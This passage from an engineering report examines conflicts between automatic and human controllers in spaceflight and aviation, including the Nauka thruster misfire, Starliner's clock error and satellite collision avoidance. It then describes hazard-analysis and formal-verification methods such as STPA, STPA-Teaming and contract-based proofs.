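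The station turned over backwards one and a half times, about 540 degrees, and then made a half turn forwards to its original position. Scoville described the motion in an interview that the NZ Herald reprinted from *The New York Times*. The rotation peaked at 0.56 degrees per second, so the crew felt almost nothing. NASA first reported a tilt of 45 degrees, a reading taken while Nauka was still firing, and corrected the figure to about 540 degrees five days later.

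Nobody could command Nauka to stop during the firing. The module had just docked, so controllers could not yet send it commands through the station. They could send them only directly from ground stations in Russia, and when the firing began, the next pass over those stations was 70 minutes away.

Scoville said that the thrusters petered out after about 15 minutes and that he did not know why. Odyssey (2021), a company that employed two of the flight controllers working that day, says they fired for about 20 minutes. James Oberg (2021), a former mission control engineer, thinks the fuel probably ran out, as he writes in *Space Station Incident Demands Independent Investigation*. SpaceNews reported that Russian controllers turned the thrusters off, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of a command link. The controllers did disable the thrusters later to prevent a repeat, during the pass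 over Russia according to Bartels (2021) in *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire*.

### What set Nauka off

Russian officials gave three explanations within a week. Vladimir Solovyov of Energia, the company that built Nauka, blamed a brief software failure in which "a direct command was mistakenly implemented" to fire the engines for withdrawal. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the space agency Roscosmos, cited a "human factor" and said people had relaxed after the docking (Osborn and Marrow, 2021, *Russia blames software glitch after space station briefly thrown out of control*). Sergei Krikalev, who ran Roscosmos's crewed programmes, attributed the firing to a fault that left the control system working as if Nauka had not yet docked (The Moscow Times, 2021, *Space Station Docking Mishap Could Have Knock-On Effects*).

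All three could be true, but they point to different sources of misalignment. If Krikalev is right, the first source was incorrect information about the module's situation. Withdrawing is sensible for an undocked module if an approach goes wrong, and a module with correct information would have stayed put. If a person sent or prepared the command by mistake, Nauka was carrying out an order and the error lay outside its control system. Solovyov did not say in his statement where the command came from.

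Oberg wrote that the Russian side had ruled out a formal investigation. Carreau reported in *NASA, Roscosmos To Assess Nauka Docking Incident* that the two agencies were assembling teams of experts to assess the firings. The public explanations remain a few sentences long, and none describes the fault in enough detail for an outside engineer to check it.

The accounts also differ on who or what decided to fire Zvezda's thrusters. Bartels reports that the station detected the drift and automatically ordered Zvezda to respond. Odyssey credits its two employees with leading the reconfiguration that made the thrusters available. Oberg thought the response was mostly automatic but called the exact actions unclear. If the response was automatic, two control functions worked against each other with no human decision in between.

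Whatever started the firing, the station had no way to resolve the conflict it caused. Nauka and the station had been a single body with two independent control systems for more than three hours, because the latches had closed before the command link was ready. Zvezda's thrusters correctly resisted the unwanted rotation, as they would have resisted any other disturbance, but as a result both sides burned propellant and loaded the structure between them. This is an *unsettled conflict*. Correct information about what Nauka was doing would not have ended it, because Zvezda had no authority to switch Nauka's thrusters off.

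Oberg asked why NASA had approved the docking of a module with powerful thrusters and no means of disarming them quickly. He blamed a wish to keep good relations with Moscow, but his evidence is mainly the history of earlier programmes. The engineering question is valid even if the political claim is wrong. A device that disabled the thrusters once the module latched, or a command link that worked before latching, would have helped against any of the three stated causes.

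Neither agency reported any damage from the incident. NASA said the seven people on board were never in danger, although contact with them dropped out twice, once for four minutes and once for seven. Krikalev said specialists still had to work out how much the extra load had stressed the station. Joel Montalbano, NASA's station manager, could recall only two or three earlier cases in more than 20 years of a docked vehicle's thrusters misfiring.

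### Starliner, 2019: the wrong time

Because of Nauka, NASA postponed an uncrewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule planned for the next day. It was the second attempt at this test. The first, on 20 December 2019, went wrong within an hour of launch.

As planned, an Atlas V rocket released Starliner just short of orbit. The capsule then had to fire its own engines in an *orbital insertion burn*. It timed such manoeuvres by a mission clock, which it set from the rocket's clock. The rocket sets the correct time only when the terminal count, the final part of the countdown, begins. Starliner read the rocket's clock before then and never read it again, so its mission clock was 11 hours off (NASASpaceflight, 2020).

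Because its clock was wrong, Starliner was in the wrong phase of its program after separation. It missed the insertion burn, and its thrusters used propellant controlling its attitude. Controllers got it into a stable orbit with a long, inefficient burn, but it could no longer go to the station. Radio interference also made the spacecraft harder to command. It landed two days later, within 200 metres of the centre of the target area.

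Starliner's misalignment came mainly from wrong information. Holding a steady attitude and waiting for the next scheduled burn are reasonable at some points in a flight. The Amsterdam crash also began with a function acting as if the aircraft were in a different phase of flight. Starliner's case is simpler because no second function made things worse by pursuing its own objective, so describing it as a software bug leaves out very little.

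Comparing objectives does suggest one further safeguard, which is to check the capsule's clock against the time of separation from the rocket. Separation happens at a predictable time after lift-off, so a clock that is hours off at that point must be wrong. This check would have caught this error and others that nobody had thought of, just as comparing two sensors would have helped the 737 MAX. The designers would still have had to decide what the capsule should do when the clock didn't match.

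### The test that stopped too soon

Boeing had tested the software for this part of the flight. It sent Starliner's avionics to Denver, where engineers from United Launch Alliance, the maker of the Atlas V, ran them with the rocket's systems in a simulated launch. The simulation ended just after separation. A second test started at that point and included the insertion burn.

John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, said that continuing the joint test through the time of the burn would have revealed that the capsule would miss it. Aerospace America's *Complete findings from NASA-Boeing review coming next week* quotes him as saying that the team preferred "multiple tests with chunks of the mission", a common practice in the industry. Each chunk could pass because the error was in what was passed from one to the next. The first chunk did not include the burn, and the second presumably began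 with a correct clock.

After the missed burn, engineers searched the rest of the software and found a second error before the capsule came home. Shortly before re-entry, Starliner drops its service module, which must then fire thrusters to move clear. The software mapped those thrusters incorrectly, so the service module could have struck the capsule. Engineers sent up a correction in time. This was also a case of *wrong information*, but about the spacecraft itself rather than its situation.

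A longer test would not necessarily have found the thruster-mapping error. Boeing had checked the thruster commands on an emulator, a stand-in for the real hardware, that came from other programmes and had never been updated with Starliner's thruster map. The hardware with the correct map had gone to New Mexico for an engine test. An end-to-end simulation on the same emulator would have contained the same mistake, so Boeing needed a more realistic test as well as a longer one. Ground testing also missed the deadlock that stopped Remote Agent, an autonomous program on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe.

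A joint NASA and Boeing review team recommended 61 corrective and preventive actions for the two software errors. NASA grouped the actions into code changes, better engineering reviews, more realistic testing of all phases of flight, and software checks whenever the hardware design changes. The team also found organisational weaknesses at Boeing, and NASA concluded that its own oversight needed to improve. NASA classed the flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004. Boeing promised to simulate every later flight from launch to docking and from undocking to landing.

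### Aeolus and Starlink 44: who should move?

Nauka and Zvezda served the same station, and Starliner had one owner. But two satellites on crossing paths may have operators whose only shared goal is to avoid a collision. Either operator can usually prevent one by moving its satellite, but moving uses propellant and shortens the satellite's working life, so each would rather the other did it.

In late August 2019, US Air Force tracking data showed that Aeolus, a European Space Agency (ESA) wind-measuring satellite, might hit Starlink 44, one of SpaceX's internet satellites, on 2 September. Starlink 44 would normally have orbited at 550 kilometres, but SpaceX had lowered it to about 310 kilometres to test its propulsion, which brought it near Aeolus. Starlink satellites can avoid collisions automatically, but SpaceX used that function only in normal operating orbits and had switched it off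 on Starlink 44, according to The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*.

On 28 August the two teams exchanged emails. The chance of a collision was then about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX replied that it did not plan to move its satellite. Both operators had a threshold of 1 in 10,000, and neither saw a need to act at that point, though some news reports later described SpaceX's reply as a refusal. The estimate passed the threshold the following evening. In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *SpaceX wouldn't move its satellite despite collision warning, ESA claims (updated)* (2019), SpaceX said that a fault in its paging system kept its operator from seeing the later messages.

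By Sunday 1 September the collision risk was around 1 in 1,000, and ESA sent Aeolus the commands to move. According to ESA (2019), the satellite fired its thrusters three times the next morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter, to climb 350 metres and pass over Starlink 44.

SpaceX's silence was less of a problem than it sounds. Holger Krag, then ESA's head of space safety, was content for Starlink 44 to stay where it was. Popular Science's *European and SpaceX operators avoided a satellite collision… over email* quotes him as saying "Only one needs to take action". If Starlink 44 had also climbed 350 metres, the difference in height would have been the same as before either satellite moved. The Tupolev and the Boeing at Überlingen collided in this way, while both were descending.

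The faulty pager caused *missing information*, but repairing it would not have settled which satellite should move. SpaceX said that if its operator had seen the messages, the company would have worked that out with ESA. They had no rule to consult, and Krag told *Forbes* that "it's all goodwill". The Aeolus case is therefore an *unsettled conflict*, which the faulty pager made somewhat harder to resolve.

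Having equal thresholds did not help, because both operators have a reason to move at the same moment, when the estimated risk crosses 1 in 10,000, and neither has one before. A rule that made one of them responsible would fix this, but Steph Earle, who led the US Federal Aviation Administration's space traffic programme, argued against a strict one in 2019. He preferred to let operators work out the more efficient manoeuvre together, since a fixed rule could require the satellite with less fuel to spare to move. That argument is reasonable for one encounter between two teams that reply to each other, but it gets weaker as the number of encounters grows.

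### Agreeing in advance

Under a rule that NASA and SpaceX adopted in March 2021, Starlink satellites move to avoid a collision, either automatically or on command, and NASA's satellites stay put. Astronomy's *Who has the right of way in space?* explains that NASA gave up its freedom to move so that the two would not manoeuvre into each other. The agreement cites Starlink's ability to manoeuvre autonomously as the reason for closer cooperation. NASA can now predict that a Starlink satellite will move, but it could not reliably predict an automatic decision by Starlink that depended on NASA's own decision.

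Such an agreement covers only one pair of operators, so fifty operators would need 1,225 agreements to cover every pair. Each agreement also depends on one side being willing to wait, so it fails when both fleets steer themselves.

NASA faced that problem with Starling, a group of four small satellites built to test autonomous swarms. SpaceNews reported that NASA first planned to fly them at 555 kilometres, in Starlink's operating region. As a safeguard, operators usually submit planned manoeuvres to the US military, which checks them against the paths of other objects. These checks run every eight hours, and operators have to allow 16 hours in case they miss a check. In that time, two automatic fleets could each plan a manoeuvre without access to the other's plan.

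SpaceX and NASA therefore designed a faster service. An operator submits its satellite's trajectory, quickly learns of any close approach, and can then accept responsibility for moving. In a test that NASA described in 2025, Starling accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and flew the manoeuvre without help from the ground. This reversed the roles in the 2021 agreement, which suggests that who moves matters less than whether both sides know beforehand. The test showed that the exchange can work between two willing partners, but not how the service would cope with thousands of such encounters or with an operator that accepted responsibility and then failed to move.

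SpaceX has since built a larger tracking and screening system called Stargaze, which uses the star cameras on its satellites to observe passing objects. SpaceX says it returns results within minutes instead of hours. In one case, another operator's satellite manoeuvred five hours before a close approach with a Starlink satellite, cutting the predicted distance between them to 60 metres. The Starlink satellite then moved out of the way. SpaceX says the older systems would have been too slow for it to do so. According to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX unveils space traffic management system*, operators must share their satellites' predicted paths to take part.

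### Starlink moves for almost everyone

SpaceX reports its avoidance manoeuvres to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) twice a year. The figures below come from Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025), Bela (2026) and SpaceX (2026).

| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
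| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The number of manoeuvres roughly quadrupled in a year and a half, but the danger did not necessarily grow as fast, because SpaceX also lowered its threshold for moving a satellite, which makes moves more frequent. Its satellites now move when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while SpaceX says the industry standard is still 1 in 10,000. In another count, the UK's National Space Operations Centre (NSpOC, 2026) found that collision risks to UK-licensed satellites were 16% lower in July 2026 than in June, and below their 12-month average.

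The difference in thresholds now works as an unwritten right-of-way rule. Suppose Starlink and another operator both estimate the risk of a collision at 1 in 100,000. Starlink moves its satellite and the risk falls, so it never reaches the other operator's threshold, and the two don't have to email each other. According to SpaceX, other operators' satellites moved fewer than 20 times for Starlink in the six months to May 2026, excluding operators with special agreements.

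This arrangement depends on Starlink being the only large fleet with such a low threshold. If a second fleet adopted the same one, both would again start manoeuvring at the same time. The arrangement also fails when the two operators calculate very different risks from different data, or when the risk jumps past both thresholds at once, as can happen after a late manoeuvre.

The special agreements cover satellites that are only passing through Starlink's altitudes. The passing satellite has the first chance to move, well before the encounter, and Starlink acts shortly before it if any risk remains. Air traffic control and TCAS act in much the same order, but at Überlingen their instructions overlapped. Satellite operators can avoid such an overlap only if the first finishes moving and publishes its new path before the second has to decide.

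SpaceX complains that many operators do not share such data. Some publish their satellites' predicted paths only occasionally or too late, and some of the published paths are physically impossible. It says Chinese and Russian operators in particular often share neither paths nor contact details. If SpaceX cannot reach an operator in a high-risk case, it moves its own satellite. The company has an interest in making this argument because it wants the FCC to impose the same reporting duties on its competitors, and Bela notes that Chinese operators have their own safety complaints about Starlink. Still, a single Chinese experimental satellite, Honghu-2, accounted for 1,143 Starlink manoeuvres in the second half of 2025 and 1,740 in the following six months.

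### Safe encounters and a safe orbit

A risk threshold for each encounter is also a poor measure of the safety of an orbit as a whole. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, says that a manoeuvre typically leaves a collision risk of about one in a million, which is negligible for a single encounter. Over a million such encounters, though, the expected number of collisions is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Lewis estimates that Starlink could reach a total of one million manoeuvres by June 2027 (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*).

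Lewis's round figure is probably too high for Starlink, because a remaining risk of one in a million would still exceed SpaceX's threshold and should trigger another manoeuvre. If the remaining risk after each manoeuvre is 3 in 10 million, the 355,848 manoeuvres in the year to May 2026 would imply about 0.11 collisions a year, or one every nine years. His point still holds. The total risk rises with the number of encounters even when each one is within the operator's threshold, and no operator's threshold limits the total.

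Lowering the threshold further would reduce this risk but require more avoidance maneuvers, which use up fuel. Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, says the collision estimates are highly inaccurate because nobody can predict how space weather will change the drag on a satellite. He says satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts". His criticism applies equally to the calculation above, which assumes the estimated probabilities are accurate.

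Close approaches will probably increase faster than the number of satellites. Sgobba points out that doubling the satellites in one region roughly quadruples the pairs that could meet. Working satellites increased from about 10,000 in 2024 to about 16,000 in 2026, which raised the number of possible pairs from about 50 million to 128 million, although most of those pairs never come close. SpaceX has applied to expand Starlink to 100,000 satellites. Amazon is deploying its own fleet, and China's Thousand Sails fleet will probably share some of Starlink's region.

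Sgobba wants regulators to make applicants disclose, before they get a licence, how many avoidance manoeuvres their fleet will need each year and whether it has the fuel and automation to make them. SpaceX wants every operator to report on its satellites and regulators to check the quality of the paths operators publish. Both proposals would give operators better information, but neither includes a rule for who moves when satellites from two self-steering fleets approach each other.

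Lewis proposes keeping large fleets at separate altitudes so that they seldom have to decide how to avoid a collision. He acknowledges that the first company to occupy an altitude would keep everyone else out of it.

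## Hazard analysis of agents that share control

Operators can keep two satellite fleets at different altitudes, but a pilot and an automatic throttle have to use the same engines. When designers cannot separate two agents, they need to find conflicts between them before flight. *Hazard analysis* is a structured search, during design, for ways a system could cause a loss.

Most older methods look for failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each component can break and work out what would happen next. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from a loss, trace it back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and combine their probabilities. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that these calculations assume that components fail independently and behave the same alone as they do together. It cites an aircraft battery whose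 maker expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, and the malfunction also cut power to the system that should have cleared the smoke.

### Losses in which nothing failed

The software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, was supposed to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this signal, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas suggest that the requirements left it out because the software was not meant to be running at that point. The programmers had started the software early to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

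Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, marks each event in the sequence "as planned", "within design spec", "as required" or "as specified", up to the impact at about 80 kilometres per hour. The lander sent no data during its descent, so this sequence is only the investigators' most probable explanation. Still, an engineer could have tested every part against its specification without finding the problem.

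A safeguard contributed to the crash of a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so the airliner blocked them until switches in its landing gear registered its weight. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers still blocked, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

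Searching for broken parts would not lead an analyst to "engines shut down too early" or "reversers blocked on the runway", although a careful analyst could have included both events in a fault tree. Robertson (2019), who analysed an uncrewed wingman for fighter pilots, makes the related point that earlier safety studies of such aircraft calculated how likely a component was to fail, which is a different task from preventing a hazard.

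### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a problem of control. In their example, if every airline flew whenever and wherever suited it best, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. Air traffic control keeps them apart and manages the total flow, even though this may not give each aircraft its best route. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a search for ways such control could be inadequate. The automatic thrust restoration (ATR) that added power to surging engines over Stockholm in 1991 can illustrate its four steps.

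The analyst first lists the *losses* that the people involved want to prevent, which here are death or injury (L-1) and damage to the aircraft (L-2). A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. For ATR, one hazard is that the aircraft has too little thrust to stay clear of the ground (H-1). The analyst then inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the aircraft must keep enough thrust to stay clear of the ground.

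Leveson and Thomas warn against listing "engine failure" as a hazard, because it is only one possible cause of a hazard. An analyst who started from engine failure would look for ways ATR might not make up for a failed engine, while one who started from too little thrust would also have reason to look for ways ATR might destroy a working engine.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of which parts command which others and what information comes back. The crew and the automatic throttle both command the engines. ATR receives the engines' pressure ratios and fan speeds, while the crew read their instruments and can hear and feel the engines. Each controller also has a *process model*, the information it holds about the state of what it controls.

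Drawing this diagram would have been enough to show that two controllers could move the same levers in opposite directions and that ATR had no way to tell the crew it was acting. Listing the information each task needs reveals a third weakness. To restore thrust after an engine failure, ATR needed to distinguish a failure from a surge, which it could not do.

In the third step, the analyst looks for situations in which each command would be unsafe. The analyst describes each *unsafe control action* by its controller, command, situation and resulting hazard. There are four types, and all of those below can lead to H-1.

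| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | ATR does not increase thrust when one engine has failed and the other produces too little to keep the aircraft climbing |
| Provided | ATR increases thrust on an engine that is surging |
| Too early, too late or out of order | ATR increases thrust only when the aircraft is already too low to recover |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | ATR keeps increasing thrust after the crew have begun to reduce it |

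The second row gives the design constraint that was missing in 1991: *ATR must not increase thrust on an engine that is surging.*

The last step is to write *causal scenarios*, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. Some explain why a controller would give the wrong command. ATR might do so because its process model includes failed engines but not surging ones. Others explain how a correct command could have no effect. For example, a pilot might pull a lever back, and the automatic throttle might push it forward again. Thomas lists such conflicting commands as a cause. These scenarios lead to more specific requirements, such as a sensor that can detect a surge, separate control of the two levers, and a rule that the automatic throttle must not move a lever once a pilot has pulled it back.

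The requirements can conflict. If one engine has failed near the ground and the other is surging, the first row of the table calls for more thrust and the second forbids it. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, but that does not help here because violating either requirement could lead to the same deaths. To decide which requirement takes priority, the designers would need to know how long a surging engine lasts at high power.

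*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) applies the same four types to a learned controller. The first three steps require only the controller's commands and the feedback it receives, not its internal rules. The fourth is harder because a neural network's process model isn't written down the way ATR's conditions for a failed engine are, so an analyst has to infer it from the network's behaviour.

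### How much hindsight helps

The row about surging is easy to write after the accident, but examining every combination of engine states is useful only if the analyst has listed the right states. If each of two engines can be normal or failed, there are four combinations, and ATR looks reasonable in all of them. Adding "surging" as a third state makes nine combinations, five of which include a surge.

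An engine specialist could have supplied the missing state, because STPA requires analysts to consider when each command would be dangerous. But experienced people miss relevant situations too. One team that applied STPA to flight testing "kept missing the timing context" (Wijayratne, 2024). The team had classed an equipment operator cutting the power to end a test as unsafe, because the aircraft's control laws would change abruptly. They then realised that cutting the power was sometimes right. They had also classed the pilot intervening before a fault-simulation program had finished as unsafe, although they wanted the pilot to intervene if the program itself went wrong.

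The best check on hindsight is to have analysts study a system that has had an accident without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas write that in some of these trials only STPA revealed the cause, and that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods had found and many more, at much lower cost. These results are encouraging, but Leveson created the method, and their handbook deliberately leaves out most references and refers readers to talks at MIT's own STPA workshops. They do not report how many blind trials there were or how often STPA missed the cause.

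### Nine ways for controllers to depend on each other

Analysts usually examine one controller's commands at a time. They consider a second controller only as part of the situation, and only if they think to include it. In *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) set out to make the analysis of interactions between controllers systematic. They describe nine *collaborative control dynamics*, or ways that controllers in a team depend on one another. Several were present in the accidents and incidents described in the previous two sections.

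| Dynamic | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers at the same level fit their actions together | Two TCAS units choosing opposite directions |
| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers help one another complete a control task | An autopilot holding the path while an autothrottle holds the speed |
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers have matching information about the situation | Missing at Überlingen, where the controller did not know what TCAS had instructed |
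| Shared authority | Several controllers can command the same thing | MCAS and the pilots both moving the tail |
| Transfer of authority | Control passes from one to another | Autoland taking over from a pilot |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may command changes during operation | Starling accepting responsibility for one avoidance manoeuvre |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | A drone taking over as leader of its group |
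| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | Nauka docking with the space station |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | Nauka's command link, available only over Russia |

Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, ranging from collision avoidance to drone light shows. In this sample, systems still in development combined more of these dynamics than systems already in service. The researchers acknowledge that the sample does not represent the whole industry, but it suggests that designers are planning more complicated teams than engineers have experience operating.

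### Searching for unsafe combinations

In the MIT doctoral thesis *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin (2024) built these dynamics into a method called STPA-Teaming. The analyst looks for unsafe combinations of control actions instead of examining each controller's commands separately.

If two controllers, c₁ and c₂, can each provide or not provide each of two actions, u₁ and u₂, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analyst considers when each would be hazardous. If c₁ is the crew, c₂ is ATR, and the actions are increasing and reducing thrust, only eight combinations remain, because ATR cannot reduce thrust. In one of them, the crew reduce thrust while ATR increases it, which is hazardous when an engine is surging. An analyst who had never heard of the Stockholm accident would still list this combination, but would have to think of the surge.

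A second list deals with timing. It compares when c₁ starts or ends u₁ with when c₂ starts or ends u₂. There are four pairs of moments, and each pair can occur in either order, so the list has eight entries. One entry would be that the automatic throttle stops controlling thrust before the pilot starts.

Kopeikin's search covers four kinds of problem with authority:

- In a *gap*, nobody takes a necessary action. After an engine failure, the crew might leave the thrust to ATR while the difference in fan speed stays just below the level at which ATR acts.
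- In an *overlap*, several controllers act on the same thing. The crew and ATR could both advance the levers and together exceed an engine limit.
- A *transfer* can go wrong if one controller lets go before another is ready.
- In a *mismatch*, authority does not fit responsibility. SAS's pilots were responsible for stopping a surge, but the automatic throttle could undo what they did with the levers.

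With n controllers and m actions there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations, so three controllers and four actions give 4,096, and the analyst has to consider the circumstances for each one. Kopeikin developed an algorithm that automates part of the search and limits the number of combinations through *abstraction*, which means leaving out detail until it is needed. Leveson and Thomas use abstraction in ordinary STPA when they treat two or three pilots as a single flight crew and separate them later.

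Abstraction can reduce the number of combinations an analyst has to examine. If the analyst first considers only whether anyone in the team provides each of the four actions, the 4,096 combinations reduce to 2⁴ = 16 cases. The analyst can set aside any case that is safe no matter who acts, and restore the detail only for the others. Three controllers can provide an action in seven ways (one alone, any two, or all three), so a case with two of the four actions present expands to 7 × 7 = 49 combinations.

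The coarser level doesn't show whether one controller or two are giving a command, so the analyst can't see overlaps. The analyst has to restore the detail wherever a duplicated command could be dangerous.

After finding an unsafe combination, the analyst considers how each controller might have arrived at its action, then the nine dynamics, and finally ordinary causes such as faulty feedback. Kopeikin and colleagues give an example from an earlier STPA study of a fleet of uncrewed aircraft, in which a fleet controller proposes plans and a human operator approves them. The operator may approve a plan too late for it to serve the mission, because the fleet controller revises its plans so often that the operator never finishes reviewing one. The mission suffers even if each revision improves the plan. A search for failed components would find nothing wrong with either the fleet controller or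 the operator.

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same team had missed. This is direct evidence that looking at combinations can add something. The evidence that the nine dynamics led to the new findings is weaker, because a second analysis often finds something new whatever method it uses, and Kopeikin both invented the method and applied it. A fairer test would give the same system to separate groups of analysts, some using ordinary STPA and some using STPA-Teaming. A newly found cause may also be unlikely, and STPA does not estimate probabilities.

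### Misaligned intent among Norwegian drone crews

Another extension, *STPA-Coordination*, comes from a 2017 MIT thesis by K. E. Johnson. It has nine elements of its own, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Valkyrie, a multi-drone system at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

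Valkyrie operators train for five days, with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days flying. They manage up to three drones at a time and switch between two roles. The mission operator assigns tasks, and the vehicle operator handles launches, landings and batteries. Researchers collected voice recordings, system messages and observers' notes. They focused their analysis on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the crew completed the other under low cloud.

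The observers recorded misaligned intent between the operators and the drones. Operators were unsure which sensor a drone would prioritize and whether it would continue a task. They also sometimes misread whether a colleague was giving an order or a suggestion, particularly when switching roles, and this delayed tasks. Frequent alerts such as "new detection" led them to miss other information. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a radio link dropped out or a battery ran low.

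"Misaligned intent" here is broader than misaligned objectives, because an operator can be surprised by a drone that is doing exactly what the mission needs. Stensrud and colleagues report delays and missed cues, but no accident. A drone that continued with an old task after the mission had changed would be misaligned in the stricter sense, and an operator who is unsure how long the drone will persist with a task would find this harder to notice.

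Based on these observations, Stensrud and colleagues recommend making the interface show clearly each task's status and who has authority to give orders, including more changing scenarios in training, and strengthening the drones' fail-safe software. They conclude that the constraints and training directly improved predictability and clarity of authority, but they give no before-and-after measurements.

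The study also credits STPA-Coordination with a completeness that "ad-hoc methods" could not achieve, but it reports no ad-hoc analysis of the same sessions for comparison. The observers had noticed the coordination problems before the analysis began, so the study shows that STPA-Coordination can organise known problems and turn them into requirements, not that it would have predicted them. Testing that would require an analysis completed before the flights.

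### From a constraint to a working safeguard

Much of the work in STPA still depends on individual judgment. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that analysts need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. *FASR* (2026) describes most of the steps as manual work that can be slow and error-prone, and presents a tool that automates the search for unsafe control actions. A tool can make the search more consistent, but it works from a model of the system, so it cannot examine engine surges if the engineers who build the model leave them out.

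Independent evidence on teams of people and machines is also scarce. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025) examine electric vertical-takeoff aircraft that divide work between pilots and automation in unfamiliar ways. They call for relevant, reproducible research to support the safety of these aircraft. STPA-Teaming would be reproducible if separate groups of analysts, given the same design, found largely the same unsafe combinations.

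An aircraft can be unsafe even when its list of safety constraints is correct and complete, because engineers can implement a constraint badly. For example, ATR must not increase thrust on an engine that is surging, but a surge detector might react too slowly, or a later software update might bypass it. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes how to turn unsafe control actions into a model of safe behaviour. The model is precise enough for engineers to check a design against, but proving that the design never violates a constraint is a separate task.

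## Model checking and proof before flight

To prove that a design never violates a safety constraint, engineers write the constraint and a model of the design in a notation precise enough for a computer to analyze. A *model checker* then examines every state the model can reach and returns any sequence of events that breaks the constraint. A *theorem prover* helps engineers build a proof that covers infinitely many states at once, which they need for continuous quantities such as height and speed.

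### Contracts between components

A model of a whole aircraft is usually too large to check in one piece, so engineers check components separately and combine the results. They give each component i a *contract*:

Aᵢ → Gᵢ

If the assumption Aᵢ about its surroundings holds, the component guarantees the behaviour Gᵢ. Suppose the guarantees together imply the property P that the whole system should have. P still follows only if every assumption holds, so something has to secure each one, either the other components' guarantees or a fact E about the environment. For two components, engineers have to show three things (∧ means "and"):

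G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ E → P,  G₂ ∧ E → A₁,  G₁ ∧ E → A₂.

If each component's contract requires it to behave correctly only as long as the other does, both can misbehave from the start without breaking either contract. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring each component to meet its guarantee at each step if its assumption has held through the previous step, and by checking separately that both components start correctly.

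Suppose a module has docked with a space station, and each still has its own attitude controller. Each contract assumes that no other thruster is turning the body, and guarantees that the body will settle at that controller's target angle, θᵢ. To get there, controller i applies a turning force

τᵢ = −kᵢ(θ − θᵢ) − dᵢ × (rate of turn).

The first term pushes the body towards the target and the second damps the motion. With one controller running, the body comes to rest at θᵢ, so engineers can prove each contract. With both running, it comes to rest where the two forces cancel:

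θ = (k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂) ÷ (k₁ + k₂).

If the controllers are equally strong and their targets are 0° and 10°, the body stops at 5°. Both controllers keep pushing in opposite directions until one runs out of propellant.

Both contracts still hold, because a contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, so checking either controller alone would find no error. Engineers would find the problem when they tried to show that A₁ holds. That requires a guarantee that the module's thrusters will stay off, and the design has none, just as there was none for Nauka in 2021. The engineers could then add one.

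Some assumptions concern things that no component controls, such as weather or other people's aircraft. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes putting these in the contract too as a common way to handle an environment that is hard to model. The assumptions may still be false, but the next engineer can see from the contract what the proof depends on.

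### The Remote Agent's lock table

In May 1999, a program called Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Its operators gave it goals to achieve in a given period instead of a timed list of commands, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. One part of the program made plans, another diagnosed faults, and a third, the Executive, carried out the plans.

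The Executive ran many tasks at once, and two of them could require opposite conditions, such as the camera on and the camera off. Its designers handled this with a *lock table*. A task had to lock a condition, such as "camera on", before bringing it about, which kept other tasks from interfering. If a locked condition failed anyway, a background program called the daemon had to detect the failure and stop the tasks that depended on that condition.

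In April and May 1997, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center checked this mechanism. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they condensed about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model for the model checker SPIN. They checked two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

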